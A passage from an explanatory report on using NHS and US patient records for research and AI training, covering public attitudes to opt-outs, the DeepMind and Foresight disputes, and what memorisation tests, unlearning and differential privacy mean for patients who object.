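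Even if almost everyone surveyed said they were willing, that would be only hypothetical consent. Survey results are more useful for judging social licence. They can show that a use is within most patients' expectations or, as with the tracker's 36%, that many patients do not know they have a choice.

Many people have no firm view on sharing health data. In the German telephone survey, 43.4% of respondents were willing to share data from electronic records for research, 22.6% were opposed, and the other 34% were undecided. Under an opt-out, the undecided group's data would be used unless they objected.

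### Universities, companies and councils

People care a great deal about who will use the data. In the tracker, 46% supported NHS partnerships with universities, 42% with drug companies and 35% with technology companies. *Health data sharing in Germany* (2025) found larger differences. About 43% of people would share their data with public research institutions and 29% with private ones, while 66% were unwilling to share it with technology companies.

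People don't trust an organisation with health information just because it is publicly owned. In research by Yen and colleagues (2025), which Understanding Patient Data cites, 84% of people thought it acceptable to share health information with GPs and hospitals, compared with 23% for drug companies and 20% for local councils. People may be considering whether an organisation has a good reason to see medical information, and not just whether it makes a profit. Trust can also vary by country. In Germany, health insurers were the most trusted recipients, at 57%, while in Britain insurers are among the least trusted.

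People's objections to companies become more conditional when they have time to explain themselves. In the eight British focus groups described in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* (2026), participants generally saw universities as working in the public interest and companies as driven by profit, but they would accept a company's involvement if it clearly benefited patients. They also doubted that anonymisation would protect people with rare conditions.

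### What citizens' juries have concluded

A citizens' jury gives a small group of people time and information that survey respondents usually lack. The organisers typically choose participants by lottery, adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population. Specialists present evidence and answer questions. The participants then discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator and agree on recommendations. Researchers call this informed discussion deliberation.

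In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, worked with Understanding Patient Data on citizens' juries about giving outside organisations access to NHS data. Participants were less concerned with who got the data than with whether the arrangement was fair. They worried that companies would take too much of the value, that the benefits would go to a few organisations or regions, and that officials would make important decisions in private. The institute then recommended a central register of partnerships, audits of their effects, and a clear case for how each one benefits the public (Ada Lovelace Institute, *Turning distrust in data sharing into ‘engage, deliberate, decide’*, 2021).

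This seems to contradict the surveys, in which the user's identity makes such a difference. But survey questions often name the user without giving the terms, so people have to guess the terms from the name. Jurors can ask what the company will pay, who will check it and what the NHS will get in return. General distrust of technology companies may turn out to be an objection to particular terms, which a better contract could address. Some distrust would remain, since a contract cannot change what else a company does.

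The largest recent exercise on opt-outs was part of a programme commissioned by NHS England and the health department. NHS England's *National engagement on data* (2025) describes three groups. The main one began with 123 people and ended with 106, who met in Birmingham, Newcastle, Norwich and Oxford, and online, for 18 hours in all. Interviews and small discussions included another 72 people whom earlier research had tended to miss, including transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse. The third group, of 2,006 people, answered a ten-minute survey.

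The participants recommended keeping an opt-out system rather than moving to opt-in. They wanted patients to be able to opt out of research, but 77% of the main group thought the NHS should be able to use data for planning and improving services without offering an opt-out. About a quarter saw a strong argument for allowing no opt-outs at all. They thought people who receive free care have a social contract with the NHS and should let it use their data. This is close to Ballantyne and Schaefer's argument for a duty to contribute.

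Most of the other recommendations were about making the choice easier to understand. Participants wanted a single place to opt out, the option of refusing some uses but not others, narrow and clearly explained exemptions, and more publicity for both the opt-out and the benefits of sharing data. They also wanted the NHS to remind people from time to time whether they had opted out. This would help the many people who seem to believe, wrongly, that they have.

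### Why discussion makes people more willing

Participants in the 2025 exercise generally became more comfortable with using records for research and planning as they learned about it. Many had known little about how the NHS uses records, and hearing about the benefits gave them a reason to share. Those who mainly feared misuse were reassured to learn that the NHS removes identifiers and is moving researchers into secure data environments.

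The same lessons gave people reasons to set conditions. They began to worry about exemptions once they learned that these existed, and a presentation on how companies work with the NHS made some ask what would stop a company from selling data on. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (Casey, Dunbar and colleagues, 2025) describes Scottish workshops where participants learned that doctors' written notes can reveal far more than coded entries. They saw the value of the notes for research on subjects such as mental health, but also that a personal story could identify a patient. They broadly supported the research, provided that it had strong safeguards, human oversight and a demonstrable public benefit.

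Information does not always increase support. Understanding Patient Data found that people who knew more about how the NHS uses data were not necessarily more supportive, and refusals rose sharply when the Radboud hospital began asking each patient. Jurors receive a lot of explanation alongside people who take the subject seriously, whereas a patient may learn of a scheme from a headline. Jurors are also asked what rule would suit the whole country, which may encourage them to think more about the common good than a patient deciding about her own record at a registration desk.

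Many of the 72 people who took part in interviews and small discussions feared that even "de-identified" data could be used against them (the summary does not specify whether this meant pseudonymised or anonymous data). Others wanted to be able to refuse purposes they disapproved of, however safe the data was. Some accepted losing the planning opt-out if there were safeguards, but others wanted to keep it because fewer uses would mean fewer chances for misuse.

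### Who chooses the briefing

The organisers of a jury decide what it hears. NHS England and the health department want to use patient data, and one stated aim of the programme was to build public trust in that use. An organiser could produce a favourable verdict without saying anything false, for example by spending two hours on cancer research and ten minutes on data breaches.

The programme had some protection against bias. Privacy groups presented alongside doctors and researchers, and NHS England has published the discussion guides and much of the material participants saw, so critics can check them.

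These measures are better at catching a slanted presentation than a slanted question. The organisers divided the subject into four questions: when people should be unable to opt out, whether they should have a choice over de-identified data, how detailed their choices should be and how often they should make them. They did not ask directly whether the NHS should seek permission first. Participants discussed opt-in, but the exercise started from an opt-out.

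The organisers also did not ask the 2,006 survey respondents to choose between opt-in and opt-out, reasoning that the main group had reached a clear recommendation and most of the interviewees agreed. But the survey was meant to test the findings on people who had not taken part in the discussions, and they might have disagreed on this question in particular, since other surveys have found large majorities for opt-in. A short survey is a poor way to weigh up the arguments, but including the question would have shown how far the participants' views had moved from those of the public they were meant to represent.

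Researchers could test how much the briefing matters by running several juries with different briefings, including one written by a group such as medConfidential. If all the juries still favoured an opt-out, the objection would be much weaker.

### What a jury can decide for everyone else

In the foreword to OneLondon's *Public deliberation in the use of health and care data*, London health and technology leaders call the result of their own deliberation "a clear instruction from the public", though most of the public did not take part. At most, a well-run jury shows what people might conclude if they had the time and information to think a policy through. That is good evidence about whether the policy deserves social licence, but it cannot show that patients who never heard the presentations have accepted the policy, let alone consented to it.

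In the recommendation on planning, roughly 80 people in the main group were willing to give up the right to refuse this use of health data. They could waive that right for themselves, but not for a survivor of domestic abuse who fears that someone will trace her through her records. A government may still be justified in overriding her objection, as it does when it collects statistics on infectious disease, but it would have to rely on the public benefit and the safeguards because she has refused consent.

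The recommendation would also leave officials to decide how much AI development patients could opt out of. None of the nine recommendations mentions AI. If Janet's hospital trained a model to forecast how many dialysis machines it will need, that would probably count as planning, and she could not opt out. If a university trained one to predict which patients' kidneys will fail, that would probably count as research, and she could opt out. But a hospital could also use the university's model to forecast how many machines it will need, by adding up its patients' risks. The participants noticed that planning and research are hard to separate, and asked for a clear definition of planning before anyone removes the right to refuse it.

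## AI models trained on patient records: what was asked and what followed

Developers had been working with millions of patients' records for a decade by the time participants in NHS England's 2025 exercise debated how patients should be able to refuse research. In 2015 a London hospital trust gave Google DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. From 2023 researchers trained a model called Foresight on the records of almost everyone in England, and companies in the United States have trained similar models on even larger collections. Nobody asked these patients for permission. Both British projects came before the data protection regulator, while the American ones appear to have caused little public debate.

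### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust agreed to give DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. The transfers began that November. The records went back five years and could reveal that someone had HIV, had taken an overdose or had had an abortion. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that would alert doctors when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden and often fatal loss of kidney function.

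Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood results and contained no AI. DeepMind used the patient records to test whether the app worked safely. In work published in 2019, the company used the records of about 700,000 US veterans to train a model to predict kidney injury. The London case is still relevant because regulators had to decide whether a hospital could give an AI company so many patients' records without telling them.

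The trust relied on implied consent for direct care, the same basis on which Janet Ross's GP can send part of her record to an eye clinic. The National Data Opt-Out did not yet exist, and a Type 1 objection covered only GP records. Patients could in theory object by contacting the trust's data protection officer, but the trust had not told them about DeepMind. Most people who learned how much data was transferred learned it from a *New Scientist* report in spring 2016.

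In February 2017 the National Data Guardian, Dame Fiona Caldicott, told the trust that implied consent was the wrong basis for giving DeepMind the records, because DeepMind had received them to test an app rather than to treat patients. That July, the Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. Patients would not reasonably have expected this use, and they knew too little about it to exercise their right to object. The trust also had not shown that testing an app required 1.6 million records.

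The Commissioner did not fine the trust or stop it using Streams. The trust agreed to find a proper legal basis, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. DeepMind admitted it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data.

A patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people for misuse of private information. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. To sue for everyone, Prismall had to show that even the patient with the weakest case had a valid claim, but some of the records contained very little information. The patients therefore could not obtain compensation together, even though the regulator had found that the trust wronged them as a group.

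### How Foresight predicts the next event

*Foresight* (2022) describes the model's first version, which was trained on records from two London NHS trusts, one of them a mental health trust, and on a public dataset of American intensive-care patients. Software picked out the medical concepts in doctors' free-text notes so that the model could learn the order in which those concepts tend to occur.

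The national version uses coded entries instead of notes. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares it to autocomplete. Janet's record would become a list of codes in date order, such as type 2 diabetes, a diabetes drug, a vaccination and a hospital admission. At each point in the list, the model estimates how likely each of more than 40,000 types of event is to come next. Suppose Janet's next event was a heart attack, and the model had given this a probability of 1%. The training program would then adjust the model's weights so that it gives a heart attack a slightly higher probability after a history like hers. The program does this for more than 10 billion events, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023.

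A single model trained this way can help predict kidney failure, dementia and death. This range makes the model useful, but it also makes its purpose hard to state.

The researchers, at University College London (UCL) and King's College London, hoped the model would help the NHS intervene earlier and plan better. They also had a good reason to want everyone's data, because smaller datasets often contain too few people from minority groups or with rare diseases. An opt-in would probably have made this worse, given how unevenly patients consented at the Radboud hospital in the Netherlands.

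The project also limited who could see the data. Researchers trained Foresight inside NHS England's secure data environment, and both the model and the data had to stay there. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to either. Foresight was built on Meta's language model Llama 2, but Meta received no patient data, as Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*.

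### Which refusals counted

The GP records used to train Foresight came from NHS England's COVID-19 collection, which left out patients with a Type 1 opt-out. The model could still learn from those patients' hospital records.

The National Data Opt-Out had no effect. According to DESIblitz, NHS England said this was because the data were anonymised and so fell outside data protection law. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the regulator, attributes this instead to an exemption from the opt-out for pandemic uses of data. medConfidential accepts that exemption as legitimate for real pandemic work. But if the data were personal and the project was not really about COVID-19, neither reason would hold.

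In March 2025, 5.6% of patients had a national opt-out and 3.3% had a Type 1 opt-out. So at least 2.3% of patients, or roughly 1.4 million people, had opted out of research nationally while their GP records remained in the COVID-19 collection. If Janet had opted out only in the NHS App, she would have been one of them.

### Whether the data were anonymous

Supporters of the project described the data in ways that suggested nobody could be identified. The British Heart Foundation called them "anonymous", and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called them "anonymised". UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* said that "personal information has been stripped away".

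medConfidential argues that the data were only pseudonymised. NHS England had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code, but the code still linked all of a person's medical events. A woman who has given birth three times probably has a combination of maternity dates that nobody else in England shares. Someone who knew her children's birthdays could find her entry and then read the rest of her medical history.

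This shows that the records could identify people, but not that the researchers could have done so. They worked under rules in a controlled environment and could take nothing out without a check. Under the ICO's approach, the records could have been personal data for NHS England but anonymous for the UCL team. Even so, Michael Chapman of NHS England acknowledged that nobody can be completely certain that data this rich are anonymous, according to ZME Science.

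Although NHS England claimed that data protection law did not apply, it responded to doctors' complaints by asking its data protection officer to review whether the project was following the principles of that law. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the health department, the researchers and the ICO all now agree that the data are personal. None of them appears to have confirmed this in public, so the legal status of the data is best treated as disputed.

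### The GP bodies' complaint and the pause

The universities announced Foresight on 7 May 2025. Within a month, the joint GP IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners had complained that nobody had told it that COVID-19 GP data was being used to train an AI model. It asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England agreed to the pause, Digital Health News reported in *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). David Wrigley of the BMA told the outlet that patients should not have to worry that what they tell their GP will be fed to AI models without full safeguards.

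NHS England replied that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement under which the researchers worked. Both this and the committee's account can be true, because GPs' representatives had reviewed the wider research programme but apparently not the plan to train a general AI model within it. The agreement dated from 2020 and covered a large programme on COVID-19 and heart disease, run by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research institute Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). According to official minutes cited by medConfidential, the GP group discussed the programme in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight began in 2023, and medConfidential found no sign in the minutes that the group discussed it.

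The programme had its own board, which approved individual projects in about a month on average. medConfidential counts more than 100 projects that went through this process without appearing separately in NHS England's public register of data uses. The Data Science Centre involved members of the public in approving and shaping the research. But a few public contributors cannot speak for GPs, who had handed over their patients' records on the understanding that a particular group would review new uses.

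In June 2025 NHS England also stopped letting the programme approve its own projects and required new ones to go to its Advisory Group for Data. According to medConfidential, the group's first review did not support most of the pending projects that the programme's board had approved. This is better evidence of a weakness in the approval process than the argument about Foresight alone, because it concerns other projects and comes from NHS England's own advisers.

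Researchers can consult the organisations that hold patient records without asking each patient. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a test of whether AI could review patients' medicines safely, using a pseudonymised dataset of 2,125,549 people in Cheshire and Merseyside. The study did not need individual consent, but the local programme told the data controllers about it, and they could withdraw their patients' records. If the Foresight team had done the same, GPs could not have complained of being surprised, although patients would still have had to rely on their GPs to tell them.

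### Whether a general model can be COVID-19 research

Permission to use the GP data depended on the project being about COVID-19. NHS England describes the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic". Chris Tomlinson, who leads the project at UCL, told The Independent that predicting COVID-19 outcomes might help in the next pandemic. But the team was also testing whether the model could predict hospital admission, death within a year and the onset of more than 1,000 conditions.

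medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* calls COVID-19 "a fig leaf" and claims that, until there was an outcry, the researchers barely mentioned that the data were available only for research related to COVID-19. The claim about timing is overstated. The Independent reported the restriction in its coverage of the launch, and Digital Health News reported it the day after the announcement, in *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025). The team's own slides, *UK AI 2025*, also mention it.

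medConfidential is on firmer ground about the substance. The pandemic affected almost every part of people's health, so a researcher could describe nearly any illness as one of its indirect effects. If that is enough, limiting the data to COVID-19 research rules out very little. It is also difficult to confine a general model to one purpose during training, because it learns from every event in the records, whether or not it has anything to do with the virus. The team could restrict the questions it put to the finished model, but by then it had already used the records.

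Patients who heard in 2020 that the NHS was collecting GP data to deal with the pandemic would probably not have expected this use. They might not have opposed it, but even the British interviewees who accepted an opt-out for training AI to predict strokes wanted the research to be transparent.

### The regulator, the preprint and the latest position

The BMA complained to the ICO before medConfidential sent its own complaint in July 2025. The ICO does not seem to have published its decision. When someone requested its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO withheld part of it, according to its disclosure log (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

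The only detailed public account of the outcome therefore comes from medConfidential, which is not a neutral source. It says HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions. The ICO accepted that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, so the complaint no longer applied as originally framed. The ICO also accepted that this was a COVID-19 project, because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurance that it was. But medConfidential says the ICO also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules.

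In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint about the model, now called Foresight-E and trained on 55 million patients' records. medConfidential thinks the preprint undermines what HDR UK told the regulator, partly because it lists an HDR UK email address for data requests. The address is weak evidence, because an organisation can receive applications without having the final say on them. The programme's power to approve its own projects is a better reason to doubt that HDR UK made no decisions.

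According to passages that medConfidential quotes, the team had trained several versions by the time of the pause, including one on the full dataset. It had predicted direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes and begun to measure how accurate the predictions were. But it had not yet asked to take the results out of the secure environment, so the preprint contains none, and no one outside that environment can tell how well the national model works.

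medConfidential asks how ministers and NHS England could have praised the model in May 2025 when nobody had released any results. It suggests that the researchers must produce checked results, admit that the publicity had no basis, or admit that they broke the rules on taking results out. There is a more innocent possibility. In King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), Richard Dobson, one of the lead researchers, pointed to earlier research at two NHS trusts as evidence that Foresight could predict patients' health. That was a reasonable basis for hope. It was not a basis for NHS England's statement that the national model "demonstrates significant potential benefits".

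In November 2026 the project was still paused, and medConfidential reported that nobody had submitted it for approval. The health secretary's 2026 direction opened the COVID-19 GP data to other studies only for participants who have consented, so it would not cover a broader version of Foresight. The researchers would have to persuade the Advisory Group for Data that the model is for COVID-19 research, or ministers would have to change the rules again.

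### Models built on American records

Model developers in the United States have had access to larger datasets with fewer obstacles. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) reviews earlier models, including one trained on 3.4 million patients' records and another on 55 million. Epic, which supplies record systems to hospitals, has pooled the records of more than 300 million patients in its Cosmos dataset, with identifying details removed.

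*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes Epic's latest model, which works on the same principle as Foresight. The model represents low-dose aspirin as three codes and sorts each numerical test result into one of 30 bands. Other codes mark the passing of time, and one marks a recorded death. To estimate a patient's risk, researchers have the model continue the record many times. If 12 of 100 continuations include kidney failure, the estimated risk is 12%.

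Nagarathnam and colleagues tested whether the model could distinguish patients who would have a given outcome from those who would not. When given one adult who would have a sickle cell crisis (an attack of severe pain caused by an inherited blood disorder) and one who would not, it assigned the first a higher risk 91.5% of the time. For children, the figure was 82% to 85% for sickle cell crises and 74% to 79% for new cases of asthma. For deaths among adults, it was 82% to 94%, depending on the setting. The researchers recommend more tests of how the model performs locally and for different groups of patients before hospitals rely on it.

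The dataset for this model includes 49 million children, 14 million of them with a record of their own birth. Children cannot decide for themselves whether their records are used, and US rules did not require Epic to ask their parents. For the youngest babies, the records can include the exact time of birth. Removing the 18 listed kinds of identifier would normally remove that detail, so Epic is presumably relying on an expert's certificate instead.

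The model's design offers some incidental protection. Nagarathnam and colleagues left out procedures that appear fewer than 10,000 times and uncommon prescription details, mainly to keep the model from training on very rare events. This makes a patient who had a rare treatment less conspicuous in the training data. But common events can still form a unique sequence, as they do for the mother of three in medConfidential's example.

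Drug companies can also train models on pooled US records. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sanofi model built with a dataset of 75 million patients from TriNetX, a company that gathers hospital records for research. In initial training, which used about half of these patients, the model learned by filling in hidden events rather than predicting the next one. Du and colleagues then adapted it to predict which patients would lose control of their asthma, among other tasks. It performed about as well as published models, and often better on tasks involving laboratory tests. The researchers also calculated how much each entry in a record contributed to a prediction, so that a doctor can see whether the model relies on sensible evidence.

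Neither company needed patients' consent to use de-identified records, and patients had no general right to stop Sanofi from using them.

### What the disputes turned on

| | Royal Free and DeepMind | Foresight | Epic and Sanofi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1.6 million patients, identifiable | About 57 million people, direct identifiers removed | Over 300 million (Epic) and 75 million (Sanofi), de-identified under US rules |
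| What patients heard | Nothing specific before the press reports | General notices about COVID-19 data, then publicity after training began | No individual notice required |
| Opt-outs | None that patients knew to use | Type 1, for GP records only | No general right to object |
| Permission relied on | Implied consent for care | Agreement for COVID-19 research | US rules on de-identified data |
| What followed | Breach of the law found, app kept | Paused since June 2025, no results released | Results published |

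No developer or hospital contacted patients individually in any of these projects, so a lack of notice can't by itself explain why only some of them caused a row. It does help explain the timing of the complaints, which followed publicity, after the Royal Free's transfers had been running for about five months and Foresight for about two years.

In both British cases, the trouble was that records obtained for one purpose were used for another. Few would oppose an app that detects kidney injury or a model that predicts heart attacks in itself. The Royal Free held its records to treat patients and used them to test a product. NHS England had collected GP data for COVID-19 research, and the Foresight team trained a general model on it. Epic and TriNetX had gathered records for research in general, so training a model on them did not break a comparable promise.

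Consultation explains the Foresight dispute better than the Royal Free one. GPs had an agreement with NHS England about how their data would be used, and a committee that could complain when they thought someone had ignored the agreement. At the Royal Free, the body responsible for the records had approved the deal, and journalists and regulators challenged it. US hospitals choose to join Cosmos, and once their records count as de-identified, privacy regulators have little reason to step in. There may have been no dispute there only because no organisation had both a reason to complain and the power to act.

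Americans do sometimes object. In November 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Ascension, a large hospital chain, was sharing identifiable records of millions of patients with Google without telling the patients or their doctors. Federal health officials opened an inquiry. Google's involvement may have made both that case and the Royal Free's more contentious, but Foresight also caused a row even though no company could see the data it used. Commercial access does not always cause a row either, judging by the muted response to Sanofi's model.

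The three projects differed in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most. Foresight used GP records, covered nearly the whole population and belonged to a public health service, and any of these could have made it more controversial than the American models. All three cases also either became widely known or were ones that developers chose to publish. Other hospitals may have shared records on similar terms without anyone finding out.

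None of the cases produced direct evidence of what most of the patients thought. England's national opt-out rate was 5.6% in March 2025, before Foresight was announced, and 5.62% in the official figure that Understanding Patient Data cited in 2026. Patients may not have minded, or they may never have heard of the project. Those who looked into it would also have found that the national opt-out had not kept anyone's records out of the model.

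## What an opt-out can still do once a model is trained

When a patient opts out of a database, staff can delete the row with her NHS number or leave it out of the next release. A trained model has no such row, and deleting her record from the training file does not change the model. During training, thousands of records each changed the model's weights slightly, and each change depended on the ones before it, so nobody can simply subtract the effect of hers.

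How much this affects her privacy depends on whether the model retains details about her or only general patterns about diabetes, learned from her record and many others.

### What memorisation means

A model has memorised a patient if it can produce something about that patient that it could not have worked out from other people's records. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. If the patient has a cough and weight loss, a good model should suggest tuberculosis. But if the only recorded problems are high blood pressure and a sore knee, and the model still predicts tuberculosis because this patient's record was in its training data, it has memorised the patient.

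No opt-out can protect Janet from the first kind of prediction. Even if her record had never been used for training, a model could infer from her prescriptions that she probably has diabetes, because it learned the connection from other people's records.

Researchers test for memorisation in two main ways. A membership test tries to determine whether a record was in the training data, based on the fact that models tend to make slightly more confident predictions about records they were trained on. The tester must already have at least part of the record. A reproduction test gives the model the start of a record and checks whether it generates the rest. Researchers must also run this test on patients who were not in the training data, because a good model will predict many events correctly for anyone.

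Learning that someone was in the training data can be harmless or damaging, depending on whose data the model was trained on. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* that if a model was trained only on cancer patients, a successful membership test reveals that someone has cancer. For a model like Foresight, trained on almost everyone in England, the test would reveal very little, and the model reproducing its training data would be the greater worry.

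### What tests on health records have found

Models trained on coded records seem to memorise them only weakly. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the next event in a patient's history, as Foresight does. They used the records of 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, a research dataset from a Boston hospital. When they gave the model 320 to 400 codes from a record and had it predict the next 100, its accuracy was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher for patients in its training data than for other patients.

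The researchers also tested whether the model would reveal depression diagnoses. For 300 patients in the training data and 300 others, all diagnosed with depression, they gave the model just enough of the record to distinguish that patient from everyone else in the training data. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the model's continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others. This is only mildly reassuring, because the prompts were very short and the diagnosis may have come too late in some records for the test to reach it.

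A third test gave clearer evidence of memorisation. Stibbe and colleagues added a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record and trained a second model. No medical pattern can predict a random label, so a model can only recover it by memorising. Given one patient with each label, the model matched the labels correctly 54.9% of the time for patients in its training data and 50% of the time, which is chance, for others. When the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on just 1,000 patients, it matched the labels correctly for almost all of them. A small hospital that trains its own model may therefore expose its patients more than a national project would, a risk that *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) also describes.

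Tonekaboni and colleagues tested a different model trained on MIMIC-IV. Given only a patient's age, it did not reveal sensitive diagnoses. Given the first 50 codes of each record, it strongly predicted a mental health condition for 202 patients, and 72% of those predictions were correct. But a correct prediction can come from general medical knowledge. For two patients with other sensitive diagnoses, the predictions stayed much the same when the researchers changed the patients' ages by a few years, which suggests that the model had not memorised those individuals.

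Free text is riskier. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained language models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health, deliberately leaving in names and other identifiers. One model then reproduced 3,192 identifiers, including 901 names. Removing identifiers first would have prevented much of this, but probably not all. In 200 outputs checked by hand, the researchers found 30 identifiers that their automatic detection tool had missed, as well as 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of alcohol misuse. Memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh, so stopping early to limit memorisation would have made the model less accurate.

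### Who is most exposed

A low average detection rate can hide a few patients whose data is very easy to detect in a model's training set. For each of seven medical datasets, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and compared the models that had used a given patient's data with those that had not. On average, a test of whether a patient's data had been used did little better than chance, but for a small number of patients it was almost always right. In a dataset of 201,213 emergency patients, some remained easy to detect even when the tester knew only basics such as their age, sex, symptoms and vital signs. The models each made a single prediction, such as whether a patient will be admitted, so the results may not carry over to models that generate whole patient histories. The results are still a good reason not to rely on the reassuring averages from other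 studies.

People with long medical histories can be detected in more ways, because identifying any one of their records is enough to identify them. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a near-copy of a passage can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. The paper did not study health records in particular, but someone with a chronic illness may have dozens of almost identical clinic notes, and software that removes only exact duplicates would miss them.

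Unusual patients are also more exposed. In the emergency dataset, cancer patients' records were 18% more common among the most detectable 1% than in the whole dataset. Black patients' records were 31% more common, and Medicaid patients' records were 126% more common. There is less evidence on very rare diagnoses. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted their model with diagnoses that appeared only once in the training data and found two worrying cases, but in both, the diagnosis strongly suggested the sensitive condition.

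Larger models increase the risk. Knolle and colleagues compared models of different sizes on a set of skin images. No patients could be detected almost perfectly from the smallest model, but about one in ten could be from a much larger model, which was also better at diagnosis.

### Retraining and unlearning

The surest way to remove Janet from a model is to train a new one from scratch without her record and stop using the old one. This takes a lot of computing time. The model that Stibbe and colleagues built took four days to train, even though it was small by current standards, and Foresight's training data contained more than 30 times as many events as theirs. Retraining also requires the developers to keep everyone else's data, which they might otherwise have deleted at the end of the project.

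England's opt-out register grew by roughly 500 people a day in 2026, so nobody could retrain a national model for each objection. A developer could instead retrain on a schedule, perhaps once a year, and leave out everyone who has objected since the last version.

Approximate unlearning is meant to avoid retraining the model from scratch. A typical method trains the existing model a little further so that it gets worse at predicting Janet's record while its other predictions stay about the same. The aim is a model that resembles one trained without her data.

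It is hard to show that a trained model has forgotten a patient's data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes two kinds of check, one of which compares the model's weights with those of a model that never used the data. To make that comparison for a patient who opted out, developers would have to train a model without her data, and they could then simply use that model. They could instead test the forgetting method on a sample of patients and trust it for everyone else, but patients differ so much in how exposed they are that success with the sample might not apply to her.

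The other kind of check is to test the model's behaviour, for example with a membership test after unlearning. Most patients would not have been detected even before unlearning, so a negative result for them proves little. It is more informative for the few patients who were easy to detect beforehand, though a different attack might still succeed.

Developers of generative AI have told the ICO that retraining a model to remove someone's data would be impractical. They prefer filters that block certain outputs, according to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. A filter might stop a chatbot from printing a patient's name, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Filters would also be hard to design for a model of coded medical histories, which contains no names to block.

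### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits each person's influence during training, so developers have to choose it before they start. At every step, the program caps how far any one record can move the weights and then adds random noise. Suppose that D is a dataset that includes Janet, D′ is the same dataset without her, and M is the training procedure. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of models that it might produce,

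Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) controls how much difference Janet can make, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails. With a small ε, the developers would have been almost as likely to end up with the same model if she had never been in the data.

In practical terms, ε limits what anyone can learn from the model about whether she was included. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she was. Ignoring δ, the model can raise this to at most:

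| ε | Janet's greatest effect on the odds | Attacker's greatest certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve less. But a patient can learn almost nothing from the statement "we used differential privacy" without the value of ε.

The patient also needs to know whether the guarantee covers a whole person or a single record. If Janet has ten records and each is protected with an ε of 1, her overall guarantee can weaken to an ε of 10. Knolle and colleagues found that stronger protection made patients harder to detect, but at an ε of 1, a few patients were still easier to detect than the single-record guarantee would allow. They recommend applying the guarantee to each patient rather than each record.

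Researchers disagree about the drawbacks of differential privacy. Hatherley and colleagues warn that it takes more computing power than many health organisations have, and that it can make models less accurate, widen gaps in performance between groups and make predictions harder to explain. Knolle and colleagues cite newer work in which strong protection reduced accuracy only slightly. They still expect some trade-off between privacy and accuracy for rare diseases, because a model may need to learn a lot from a few unusual records to predict these diseases well. Differential privacy may therefore reduce accuracy most for the patients who most need its protection.

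Differential privacy ensures that removing any one patient's data would make little difference to the model, but removing the data of everyone who objects, say 5% of patients, could still change it noticeably.

### Keeping the weights in a secure environment

A custodian can instead keep the model inside a secure data environment and control who uses it, as NHS England did with Foresight. This makes attacks harder, because most require at least the ability to query the model. Knolle and colleagues needed only one ready-made comparison model and no special hardware to attack two publicly available chest X-ray models. Given one image from the training data and one from elsewhere, the attack picked the training image 61% of the time for one model and 65% for the other. The training images and the other images came from different hospitals, which may have made the task easier.

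Federated learning does not protect against these attacks, because they work on the finished model, not on the hospitals' records.

If a model stays inside the environment, hospitals can't install it on their own systems and would have to send patients' data there to get predictions. But the custodian would know where every copy is, so it could withdraw an old version after retraining, which nobody can fully do once developers have published a model's weights.

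### Whether the weights are personal data

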